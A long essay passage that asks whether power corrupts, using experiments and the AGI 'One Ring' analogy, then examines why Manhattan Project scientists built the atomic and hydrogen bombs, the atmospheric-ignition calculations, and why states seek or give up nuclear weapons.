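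If Yudkowsky is right, a founder's sincere belief that she would control AI more safely than her rivals is very weak evidence that she would, because people who later abuse power believe the same thing beforehand. One reader objected that if power corrupts everyone, a person who knows this might as well take it, since she would probably be no worse than whoever else got it. But that assumes somebody must have the power, and nobody else became king of the United States when George Washington declined to.

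An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, gives another explanation. It compares a single project that reaches AGI first to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives enormous power and corrupts those who use it. The essay argues that power corrupts in real life because it insulates people from social pressure. Most of us want some good things and some selfish things, and other people reward us for the first and punish us for the second. Since it is hard to fake good intentions all the time, this pressure improves our motives as well as our behaviour. A person with enough power no longer needs anyone's approval, and her staff stop telling her what she doesn't want to hear.

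Losing honest criticism is particularly serious for safety. Suppose five engineers each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a fault in a reactor. If all five would report it, the director has about a 97 percent chance of hearing about it. If only one still dares to bring her bad news, her chance falls to 50 percent. She may be as honest and as afraid of accidents as ever, and still think the reactor is safe because nobody has told her otherwise.

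On this account, a careful person can guard against the problem in advance by employing critics she cannot fire, submitting to outside oversight, and making sure that nobody, including herself, controls all the appointments. The essay also suggests that several competing AI projects could keep one another in check but might make high safety standards harder to maintain. On Yudkowsky's account, such measures are less promising because critics can limit what a ruler does without removing the temptation.

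### A way to tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict that powerful people will behave badly when nobody can stop them, so more examples of this do not help us choose between them. A better test would vary power and insulation from criticism separately. A large company could draw lots to decide which managers control a budget, then draw lots again to decide which managers hear frank criticism from their staff each month and which hear only praise. After a year, researchers would give every manager a chance to take some money, with each manager sure that nobody would find out.

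| | Managers who still hear criticism | Managers who hear only praise |
|---|---|---|
| **No new power** | Neither account predicts a change | Insulation predicts more taking |
| **New power** | Evolution predicts more taking | Both predict more taking |

The secrecy matters because even a corrupt manager may behave well when watched. If criticism improves people's motives, powerful managers who still hear it should stay fairly honest even in private. If power itself brings out the urge to exploit it, they should take more despite the criticism. Timing might also help distinguish the two accounts, since an evolved response could appear quickly, while insulation from criticism would take time to have an effect. Both accounts could be partly right, in which case managers with new power who hear only praise would change the most.

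Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and the available evidence is mixed. In the game run by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders took more money within a single session, before flatterers could have misled them. This fits immediate temptation better than slow isolation. But the leaders had no reason to fear their followers, so they were partly insulated from the start. Kim, Shin and Lee (2017) concluded that "the stable powerful are unethical, the unstable powerful are not". The insulation account predicts this, because a ruler who may soon lose his position still needs other people's goodwill. A follower of Yudkowsky could reply that someone in an insecure position has good reason to hide his greed.

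*Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern* tested whether people who feel powerful care less about what others think of them. Three preregistered studies found no overall evidence that they do. This is only weak evidence against the insulation account, because remembering having had power does not free anyone from needing other people's approval.

### Character and selection

Power may also reveal what people were like all along. In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) discuss how power can profoundly change its holder and also give people the freedom to express themselves. Power can allow a kind person to be kinder or a cruel person to be crueller. Sabey compares power to caffeine because he thinks it strengthens people's existing tendencies.

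Some of the numbers fit this view. Wei and Jiao found that power correlated with harmful forms of boldness, such as cheating and aggression (0.192), almost as strongly as with constructive ones, such as innovation and speaking up (0.213). *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) analysed experiments on whether feeling powerful makes people more or less helpful. In one of its models, based on 105 results, the average effect was −0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.10, so it could be zero. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) concluded that power can make people more helpful. If power simply made everyone more selfish, these studies should have found a clear drop in helping.

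Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) tested more directly whether power reveals character. Feeling powerful made people less selfish if being moral was an important part of how they saw themselves, and more selfish if it wasn't. But the game in which honest leaders also gave in to power suggests that good character does not always protect people. The view that power only reveals character is therefore probably too simple.

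If power mainly reveals character, a person who really is careful can expect to stay careful, and others should judge her by how she behaved when she had a little power and nobody was watching. Her own opinion of herself is less useful, because a scientist who has never been able to overrule anyone may not know how she would treat people she could overrule.

Ruthless people may also be more likely to reach the top, even if power changes nobody. A candidate who refuses to lie or threaten his rivals will sometimes lose to one who does both. The public would then see many corrupt rulers and conclude that power corrupted them. To separate selection from corruption, researchers can study people who received power by chance. Bendahan and colleagues assigned power at random, so ambition cannot explain why leaders with more power took more. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested looking at petty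 officials, who have not had to fight for their posts as rulers have. If they abuse their small powers too, selection is not the whole explanation.

Selection is a particular problem for someone who seeks control of a technology to slow it down. She must compete with people who are willing to move faster, and if she wins by copying them, she may no longer be able to slow down without losing her position. Even if she stays cautious, her power will attract people who want it for other reasons, and one of them may succeed her. Marcus Aurelius, who was reputed to be one of the wisest Roman emperors, left the empire to his son Commodus, who became one of the worst.

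## Why did scientists who feared the atomic bomb build it?

Several of the physicists who started work on the atomic bomb explained their reasons in letters and reports at the time. Their main reason was that Germany might build it first. That danger passed before the bomb was ready, but almost all of them kept working.

### Fear of a German bomb

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated in early 1940 that about 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Their mistake made a bomb look much easier to build than it was, for Germany as well as Britain. They were alarmed that German scientists might be thinking along the same lines and felt it was their duty to tell the British government.

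*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* described a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city. Frisch and Peierls thought no shelter could protect people on a large scale. They concluded that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a similar one (quoted in The Generalist Academy, *The atom bomb memo*, 2022). They also warned that Britain might not want to use such a weapon, because the radioactivity would kill many civilians. So they mainly wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using one, and they saw no other way to do that.

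Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, reached the same conclusion reluctantly. When he realised in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, he tried to put it out of his mind. In a passage quoted by The Independent, he recalled that he feared someone would build it but that it did not occur to him that he might. He later convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb solely to stop Germany from using one, he wrote in a passage quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005). Rotblat wrote this in 1985, with hindsight, but the memorandum shows that other physicists were making the same argument in 1940.

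Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) also called fear of a German bomb the "main motivation" for the American scientists' initiative in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*. These seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were by then arguing against a surprise attack on Japan, so they had a reason to stress Germany. But their account agrees with what Einstein, Frisch and Peierls had written before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. Together, these accounts are good evidence that fear was a reason for starting, although they don't rule out curiosity or ambition.

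### Why most of them stayed

Rotblat joined the British scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, remarked at dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admitted in *Rotblat Account* that he might not have the exact words. He was shocked but stayed because, as he recalled in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late that year he learned that they had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

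Rotblat later described why colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

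This list is one man's memory of conversations, some of which took place long after the war. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had forbidden him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Security agents had also compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that parts of it were invented, but he still had to pretend that he was leaving out of worry for his wife, who was in Poland. So his colleagues couldn't learn from his example, and those who shared his doubts could each have believed they were the only one.

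A letter from July 1945 provides better evidence of curiosity. Leo Szilard had sent Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist at Los Alamos, a petition against using the bomb on Japan. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) declined to support it. "I worked because the problems interested me", he wrote, adding that a sense of duty could have kept him out of such work but could not have got him into it against his inclinations. His admission is more believable because it was unflattering and he made it to a critic.

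Teller also thought that scientists happened to have made the bomb, and that this should not give them a say in how it was used. He thought the public should decide once it knew the facts, and that using the bomb in combat might even help by convincing everyone that the next war would be fatal. Later in life he sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Martian perspectives* (2012) contrasts this with his letter.

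Documents from the time also show a wish to end the war with Japan. Four leading scientists advised the government on using the bomb: Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. In a letter of 16 June 1945, reproduced in Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), they recognised an obligation to use the weapons to help save American lives.

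But the war with Japan cannot explain everything the scientists wanted. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that in another report of the same date, they recommended research on a hydrogen bomb that might be a thousand times more powerful. Oppenheimer had just estimated that it would take at least three years, so nobody could have expected it to shorten the war. Galison and Bernstein think the project had gained its own momentum. The scientists were exploring basic questions in physics, and they expected bigger bombs to keep the peace or win future wars.

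### The scientists who asked for a say

Some scientists in Chicago disagreed with Teller about their responsibility. Franck and colleagues said they were not experts on politics, but felt a duty to speak because they were among the few people who knew of a grave danger. They argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic facts, and that a larger stock of bombs would not prevent a surprise attack. They hoped for an international agreement, and feared that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust such an agreement required. They proposed demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

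Franck and colleagues also argued to readers who thought such an agreement was impossible that, if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay revealing the bomb. Its rivals would then start later and without knowing for certain that the bomb worked. Someone who cared only about American power could accept this argument. The group expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the American test.

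Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the project, but he now tried to limit the use of the bomb. The first draft of his petition, in Szilard (1945), *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, said that the scientists had once faced the possibility of an atomic attack on the United States, but that this danger was now "averted". It asked the president not to use atomic bombs at that stage of the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had 69 signatures besides Szilard's and allowed the bombs to be used if Japan refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail.

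Project officials treated the dissent as a security matter. On 4 July Groves asked a British official for information about Szilard, whom he accused of not cooperating wholeheartedly on secrecy, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*. Censors inked out parts of the Franck Report. By then the scientists had little power over the government, though they had given it the means to destroy cities. People who help build a weapon in the hope of controlling it may not get that control.

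### Could the bomb set the atmosphere on fire?

The scientists also had to consider whether they might cause a catastrophe by accident. In 1941 Fermi suggested to Teller that an atomic explosion could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen (*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*, 2023). When a small group met at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to discuss bombs, Teller asked whether an explosion could also ignite the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse, so the explosion might start a fusion reaction that spread around the world.

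Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called the reaction "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Compton, his superior. Bethe did the calculations and found it incredibly unlikely. He thought Teller was soon convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too when he got back.

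Nuclear burning can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses energy. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speeds. Air hot enough for this also contains very fast electrons, which give off radiation. Most of that radiation passes through the surrounding air without heating it, so the burning region cools.

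Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this argument in a report, LA-602. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted more easily than anyone expected, and still found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at temperatures far above what the bombs then under consideration could produce, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. Reaching those temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, the electrons would lose more energy in collisions with light and the reaction would stop.

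LA-602 is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, so it cannot show exactly what the scientists knew when they set off the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes Nuclear Secrecy Blog, has found references to a 1943 report but has not seen it. He also points out that LA-602 ends less confidently than it begins. It left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

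In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at the first atomic test than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions extrapolated further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects Teller of overstating the earlier uncertainty to make the new weapon sound safer. At the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior official in the project, briefly thought it had when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

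Compton's part in the story is disputed. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Some later accounts, including an addendum to Horgan's interview, give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe insisted that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was never any such probability, because ignition was impossible. But Time reported that soon after the war Bethe had told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

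The calculations compared gains and losses of energy, so they could not by themselves produce a probability like three in a million. That figure would have to include the chance that the argument contained a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the physicists had overlooked something important, and one chance in a hundred that the air would burn if they had. The total risk would then be ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit, even though every calculation indicated that the test was safe.

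The physicists had not missed anything fatal. A 1979 study by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, summarised by Nuclear Secrecy Blog, found that a nuclear fire could not spread through the seas without twenty times their actual deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

The episode shows that people committed to a project can take a catastrophic risk seriously. Teller raised the danger, the others checked it at once, and LA-602 used assumptions that made disaster look more likely. But the people who judged the risk were building the bomb, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking their work. Even Compton never saw Bethe's calculations, according to Bethe's interview with Horgan. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who raised a similar worry before an underwater test in 1946, complained that the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

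Physicists could also settle whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere without giving up the bomb. They could not calculate the danger of an arms race in the same way, and the surest way to avoid contributing to one was to stop working on the bomb. Teller, who wanted to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, meant to reassure Fermi when he told him that its danger "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

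### The hydrogen bomb

Several scientists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb more than once. The table, based on Galison and Bernstein's account, shows who supported or opposed developing it.

| | During the war | Autumn 1945 | 1947 to mid-1949 | October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oppenheimer** | For | Against | For, with doubts | Against |
| **Fermi** | For | Against | For | Against, unless the Soviets built one |
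| **Lawrence** | For | Against | Little interest | For |
| **Teller** | For | For | For | For |

After Hiroshima, the four scientists who had recommended developing the hydrogen bomb in June 1945 advised against it. Compton wrote that they would rather lose a war than win it through the human disaster the bomb would cause. They were giving up a problem that fascinated many physicists, so curiosity did not always determine what scientists recommended. Fermi supported the work again in early 1947, after the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on international control.

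The Soviet test of 1949 made the argument urgent. Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez went to Washington to lobby for a hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in his diary that they were "drooling over" it. Teller warned his colleagues that if the Soviets demonstrated the weapon first, "our situation will be hopeless".

In the earlier game of two groups deciding whether to arm, each group treats the chance that the other will arm as fixed. Teller reasoned this way, and thought being caught without the weapon would be disastrous. Oppenheimer thought the American decision would affect the Soviet one. Alvarez later testified that over lunch on 29 October, Oppenheimer argued that the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did, and would not if it didn't. Soviet physicists had been working on designs since 1948, which counts against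 Oppenheimer's hope but doesn't prove that Stalin would have refused any agreement.

Bethe gave a different reason for staying out. He and the physicist Victor Weisskopf discussed what a hydrogen-bomb war would be like, and agreed that even if their side won, they would not want to preserve the world that was left. If winning such a war is worth so little, fear of losing the arms race is a weaker reason to join it.

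The General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met from 28 to 30 October with Oppenheimer as chair. Conant opposed the weapon on moral grounds. Hartley Rowe, an engineer, agreed and said, "We built one Frankenstein." Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories, saw no moral difference between one bomb and a larger one. Lilienthal recorded on Saturday that Isidor Rabi completely disagreed with Conant. By Sunday, Rabi had joined Fermi in a statement calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". All eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build it.

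President Harry Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, when he announced that the United States would try to develop the weapon. According to later accounts of the deciding meeting, he asked whether the Soviets could build one, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice. Very few people had taken part in the debate. Scientists could not discuss the weapon in public, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had decided not to publish speculation about it for fear of encouraging the Soviets.

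Teller supported the hydrogen bomb most consistently, but his reasons changed. In 1945 he argued that knowing the full danger would help international control, and in 1949 he argued that the United States had to win a race. He had worked almost entirely on the hydrogen bomb during the last year of the war, while most of the laboratory was trying to finish the atomic bomb. This suggests he had more than one reason for wanting to build the hydrogen bomb, and a fascination with the problem fits what he had told Szilard. His distrust of the Soviet Union was also sincere, as far as anyone can tell, and the Soviets did build a hydrogen bomb.

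Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb did not last either. He dropped his objections after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951. At the 1954 hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance, he explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

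People often quote this remark of Oppenheimer's as a confession that curiosity drove the scientists, but he made it at his security hearing, while defending himself against the suspicion that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb out of disloyalty. An explanation based on technical merit helped his defense. Galison and Bernstein warn that relying too much on the hearing transcripts has made the debate look like a fight between two fixed camps. His letters from 1949 are more reliable and show mixed motives. On 21 October he told Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but he also doubted that "the miserable thing" would work and feared that the country would come to rely on it for its safety.

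It is therefore hard to tell how much his moral objection mattered in 1949, because a physicist gives up little by refusing to build a bomb that probably won't work. By the time the design was good, the danger had also changed, because North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950. A scientist who now supported the weapon could have done so out of fear, fascination or both. Bethe, who had declined to work on the bomb in 1949, went back to Los Alamos and worked on it too.

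## Why do states seek nuclear weapons, and why have some given them up?

Most American officials and scholars have said that states build nuclear weapons because an enemy has them or may soon get them. When President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, for example, he reportedly asked whether the Soviets could build one. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) argued that this "security model" fits many countries but not all, and compared it with two others. In his domestic politics model, laboratories, armed services or politicians push for the bomb because it serves their own interests. In his norms model, leaders want it because they think a great or modern country ought to have it.

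### Three models and three countries

The Soviet Union is a strong case for the security model. No higher authority protects states, so a state whose rival gets the bomb must build its own or find an ally that has one. In August 1945, just after Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the heads of his programme that "the balance has been destroyed" and that a bomb would remove a great danger. Under this model, each new arsenal frightens another neighbour. China armed after American nuclear threats in the 1950s, India after China, and Pakistan after India.

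Sagan distrusted the evidence for such chains. Leaders have an interest in claiming that they acted for national security, and scholars who know that a state built the bomb can nearly always find an earlier threat to explain it. A fairer test is to look for cases that would count against the model, such as a state that neither hurried to match a rival's new bomb nor looked hard for a nuclear ally.

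China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. American intelligence thought India could test one by about 1968, but it did not do so until 1974. India had no crash programme, and it did not consistently seek security guarantees from the nuclear powers. Instead, its officials argued over whether to build a bomb. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and the plants to separate the plutonium. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought a bomb too expensive, but agreed to let the scientists prepare a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, cancelled those preparations.

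After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists who wanted the bomb won over Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. Nobody asked the armed services how nuclear weapons would affect their plans. The defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Gandhi was unpopular at the time, with the country in recession and her government breaking a railway strike. In the month after the test, her support in opinion polls rose by a third.

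Sagan considers India's 1974 nuclear test the best case for the domestic politics model. The test would have counted against the model if the defence ministry had asked for the bomb to meet a specific threat, or if Gandhi had expected voters to punish her for it. But a leader can benefit politically from a decision she made for other reasons. Gandhi denied that politics had influenced her, though she admitted that the test would have been useful for elections. Even the scientists who pressed her for it could not say what her motive was.

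Sagan uses France as his example of a country that wanted the bomb for what it represented. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France started secret weapons research in December 1954, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which is how the French decision is usually explained. Soviet threats and American pressure forced France to withdraw from Egypt during that crisis, and the French are said to have stopped trusting American protection as a result. Britain had to withdraw too, although it already had the bomb, so it is hard to see why Suez should have taught the French that a bomb would help. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other countries faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build one.

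Charles de Gaulle, who became France's leader in 1958, told President Eisenhower that a France without world responsibility would be "unworthy of herself". When a strategist sent him a book on nuclear doctrine, he replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France. But de Gaulle also raised a security concern when he asked Eisenhower whether future presidents would risk American cities to save Paris. The comparison with West Germany is also weaker evidence than it seems, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons.

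A state that seeks nuclear weapons for prestige needs others to know it has them, so secrecy would be evidence against that motive. France tested its bomb openly in 1960, which fits the prestige explanation. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons, which suggests that it had a different motive.

Norms can also lead states to give up nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its soil. Support for keeping them rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993, yet Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1994 and had sent all the weapons away by June 1996. Sagan thought the treaty had changed what having the bomb meant. In the 1960s, getting it meant joining a prestigious "nuclear club", but in the 1990s keeping it would have put Ukraine in the company of pariahs such as Iraq and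 North Korea. Western governments also offered money and threatened to withhold it, and Ukraine never had operational control of the weapons. Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 show that the danger some realists warned of in 1993 was real, but not that Ukraine gave up the weapons because it felt safe.

Sagan accepted that the security model explains the largest number of cases, including the United States, China, Israel and Pakistan, but he argued that different states have different reasons. In *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, Farago (2025) disagrees because he thinks security considerations lie behind both the domestic politics and the norms. For example, an Indian voter who was proud of the test may have been proud partly because of China. This is a reasonable point, but if every motive counts as an indirect security motive, no decision could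 be evidence against the security model.

### Fear and pride

Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), thought that scholars had been asking the wrong question, and asked instead why any leader chooses the bomb at all. In the 1960s, forecasters expected 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s. Dozens of countries became able to build the bomb, but fewer than ten did. If ordinary motives such as security, prestige and bureaucratic interest were enough, there should be many more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the number of countries that could build the bomb and the number that did was already wide before the treaty began to matter in the mid-1970s.

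Because nobody can calculate the costs and benefits of a decision about nuclear weapons with any confidence, Hymans expected leaders to rely on their idea of what their nation is, and in particular on how it compares with its main rival. *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, the theoretical chapter of his book, sorts these ideas by whether leaders think their nation and its rival belong to some larger community or are simply opposed, and by whether they think their nation is naturally the rival's equal or beneath it.

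| | "Us and them" | "Us against them" |
|---|---|---|
| **At least their equals** | Sportsmanlike nationalist: wants nuclear technology and resents the NPT, but does not want the bomb | Oppositional nationalist: wants the bomb |
| **Beneath them** | Sportsmanlike subaltern: content with treaties | Oppositional subaltern: wants a powerful ally's protection |

Oppositional leaders feel fear when they deal with the rival. Fear makes the threat look larger and ambiguity harder to notice, and it creates an urge to act at once. A frightened person also wants to stop feeling afraid, which is not the same as wanting to be safer. Nationalist leaders feel pride. They have an illusion of control, believing their country can build the bomb and handle it without accidents, and they would rather stand alone than accept help. A leader who feels only fear will look for a protector, while one who feels only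 pride sees no need for the weapon. Hymans thought a leader with both feelings was almost certain to decide for the bomb, provided the country had some nuclear experience, was in regular contact with the rival, and let the leader make the decision.

To test this, Hymans had to measure leaders' ideas separately from what they did about the bomb, so he coded their speeches paragraph by paragraph. The rules in the book's *Appendix* require coders to go by the explicit words, read each paragraph independently, and prioritize statements about the long term over those about current affairs. Coders look for references to external actors, which can be a single country, a bloc, or the whole world. Communities that include the speaker's own country, such as NATO for an American, also count. A leader who often mentions such communities is more likely to be sportsmanlike in Hymans's sense than one who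 talks only about the enemy.

Hymans compared France, India, Australia and Argentina. By his estimates, all four were technically capable of building a bomb by 1961, faced a stronger power in their region, and had a well-placed nuclear bureaucracy. All but Australia also wanted to be a regional or great power. Only France, in 1954, and India, in 1998, chose the bomb.

In Hymans's account, Mendès France was an oppositional nationalist whose rival, Germany, was about to rearm. Argentina's leaders were proud but not very afraid of Brazil. They built nuclear plants and refused for years to join the NPT, which made American officials suspicious, but they did not decide to build a bomb. Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee ordered India's 1998 tests within weeks of taking office. According to Smith College, where Hymans taught, Vajpayee told his men that "there was no need for much thought."

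India is also the case where Hymans's theory is easiest to attack. Sagan treated the 1974 explosion as India's main decision, while Hymans dated the decision to 1998 and conceded that this date could be questioned. If India decided in 1974, the theory holds only if Indira Gandhi was an oppositional nationalist. The later date is sensible because a nuclear explosive is not the same as a usable arsenal, but choosing it favours the theory.

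In *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) called Hymans's book some of the best work in the field, but found that he tended to overinterpret the evidence. In *Three visions of the bomb*, Leah (2010) objected to an earlier article in which Hymans described a lasting change in Australia's national identity in the early 1970s, arguing that Australians held several competing ideas about nuclear weapons at once. Hymans's book partly avoids this objection because it is about the ideas of individual leaders, not whole nations.

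The speeches raise the same difficulties as Winter's counts of power imagery, since they may reflect a leader's speechwriters or a danger he already faces. Four countries are also too few to show that fear and pride together nearly always lead to the bomb. Hymans's more modest claim that the same circumstances made some leaders, but not others, want the weapon is better supported.

### The American attempt to keep control, and then to share it

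Before it had the bomb, the United States tried to stop others from getting it. General Groves of the Manhattan Project wanted to buy up the world's uranium ore. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to do this, and that September the Belgian government agreed to sell the United States and Britain ore from the Congo, which had the richest known deposit. At the end of 1945 Groves reported that countries working with the Trust controlled about 97 percent of the world's uranium production. He expected the Soviet Union to need as long as twenty years to build a bomb.

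The Soviet Union took four years to get the bomb. It mined poorer ore in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, often with forced labour. Groves had measured how much uranium was worth mining at ordinary prices, but a government that believes its survival is at stake will pay far more. The Americans saw his attempt to buy up the ore as a precaution, while Soviet officials saw two of their allies trying to make sure they could never have the weapon.

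In early 1946 the State Department asked a group of consultants for a way to share control of atomic energy among countries. David Lilienthal led the group, and Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. Their report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who supervised the work. The consultants did not think inspectors could police national programmes. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. They proposed that an international authority run the world's uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. Any country caught mining uranium on its own would then be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have plants too and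 some time to respond.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In his speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. Acheson thought the veto demand would make Soviet agreement much less likely and add little safety, since punishing a great power would mean war with or without a vote.

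Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He proposed a treaty that would ban the bomb and require all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. Arrangements for control would follow, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

The two governments disagreed most about the order of the steps, and each proposed the order that protected its own side. If the process broke down halfway under Baruch's order, the Americans would still have their bombs, and foreigners would know where the Soviet Union's uranium and laboratories were, which would be useful to anyone planning to attack them. Under Gromyko's order, the Americans would have no bombs, and the Soviets could have a secret programme that nobody had inspected. Each side could describe its own proposal as a reasonable precaution and the other's as a plan to dominate. The United States made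 agreement harder by testing an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, during the talks.

The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Better diplomacy might not have saved it. Ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a bomb to be built as fast as possible, and the US Senate probably would not have handed the American arsenal to an international body. For the talks to fail, it was enough that each government thought being cheated would be much worse than having no agreement, even if neither wanted domination, as in the game of the two groups deciding whether to arm.

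### The case for attacking first

The same fear led some people to consider attacking first. Soon after the war, Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country it was not firmly allied with make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned his remarks, and Truman publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators.

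The argument for preventive war can be tempting even to people who hate war. Suppose a war now would kill 10 million people and a war after both sides had large arsenals would kill 200 million. If attacking now were sure to prevent the later war, it would reduce expected deaths as long as the later war was more than 5 percent likely. If the attack had only an even chance of preventing the later war, that war would have to be more than 10 percent likely. People who think war is inevitable put the probability far higher than that.

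These numbers make the argument for attacking the Soviet Union first look stronger than it was. The United States had about fifty atomic bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe. An attack would also have made a possible war certain and killed people who had done nothing wrong. The Soviet Union later collapsed without the war that an attack was meant to prevent. This is only weak evidence that the danger was small, since a likely disaster can fail to happen, but it shows how badly wrong someone who was certain in 1948 that war was coming could have been.

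It is disputed whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported preventive war against the Soviet Union. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should use its temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy, and he was prepared to go to war if they refused. After a speech in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted to attack Russia. He answered that he had been describing the choice between war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, and submission. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive war a Communist invention. In 1959 he told the BBC that the story was entirely true. He said he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

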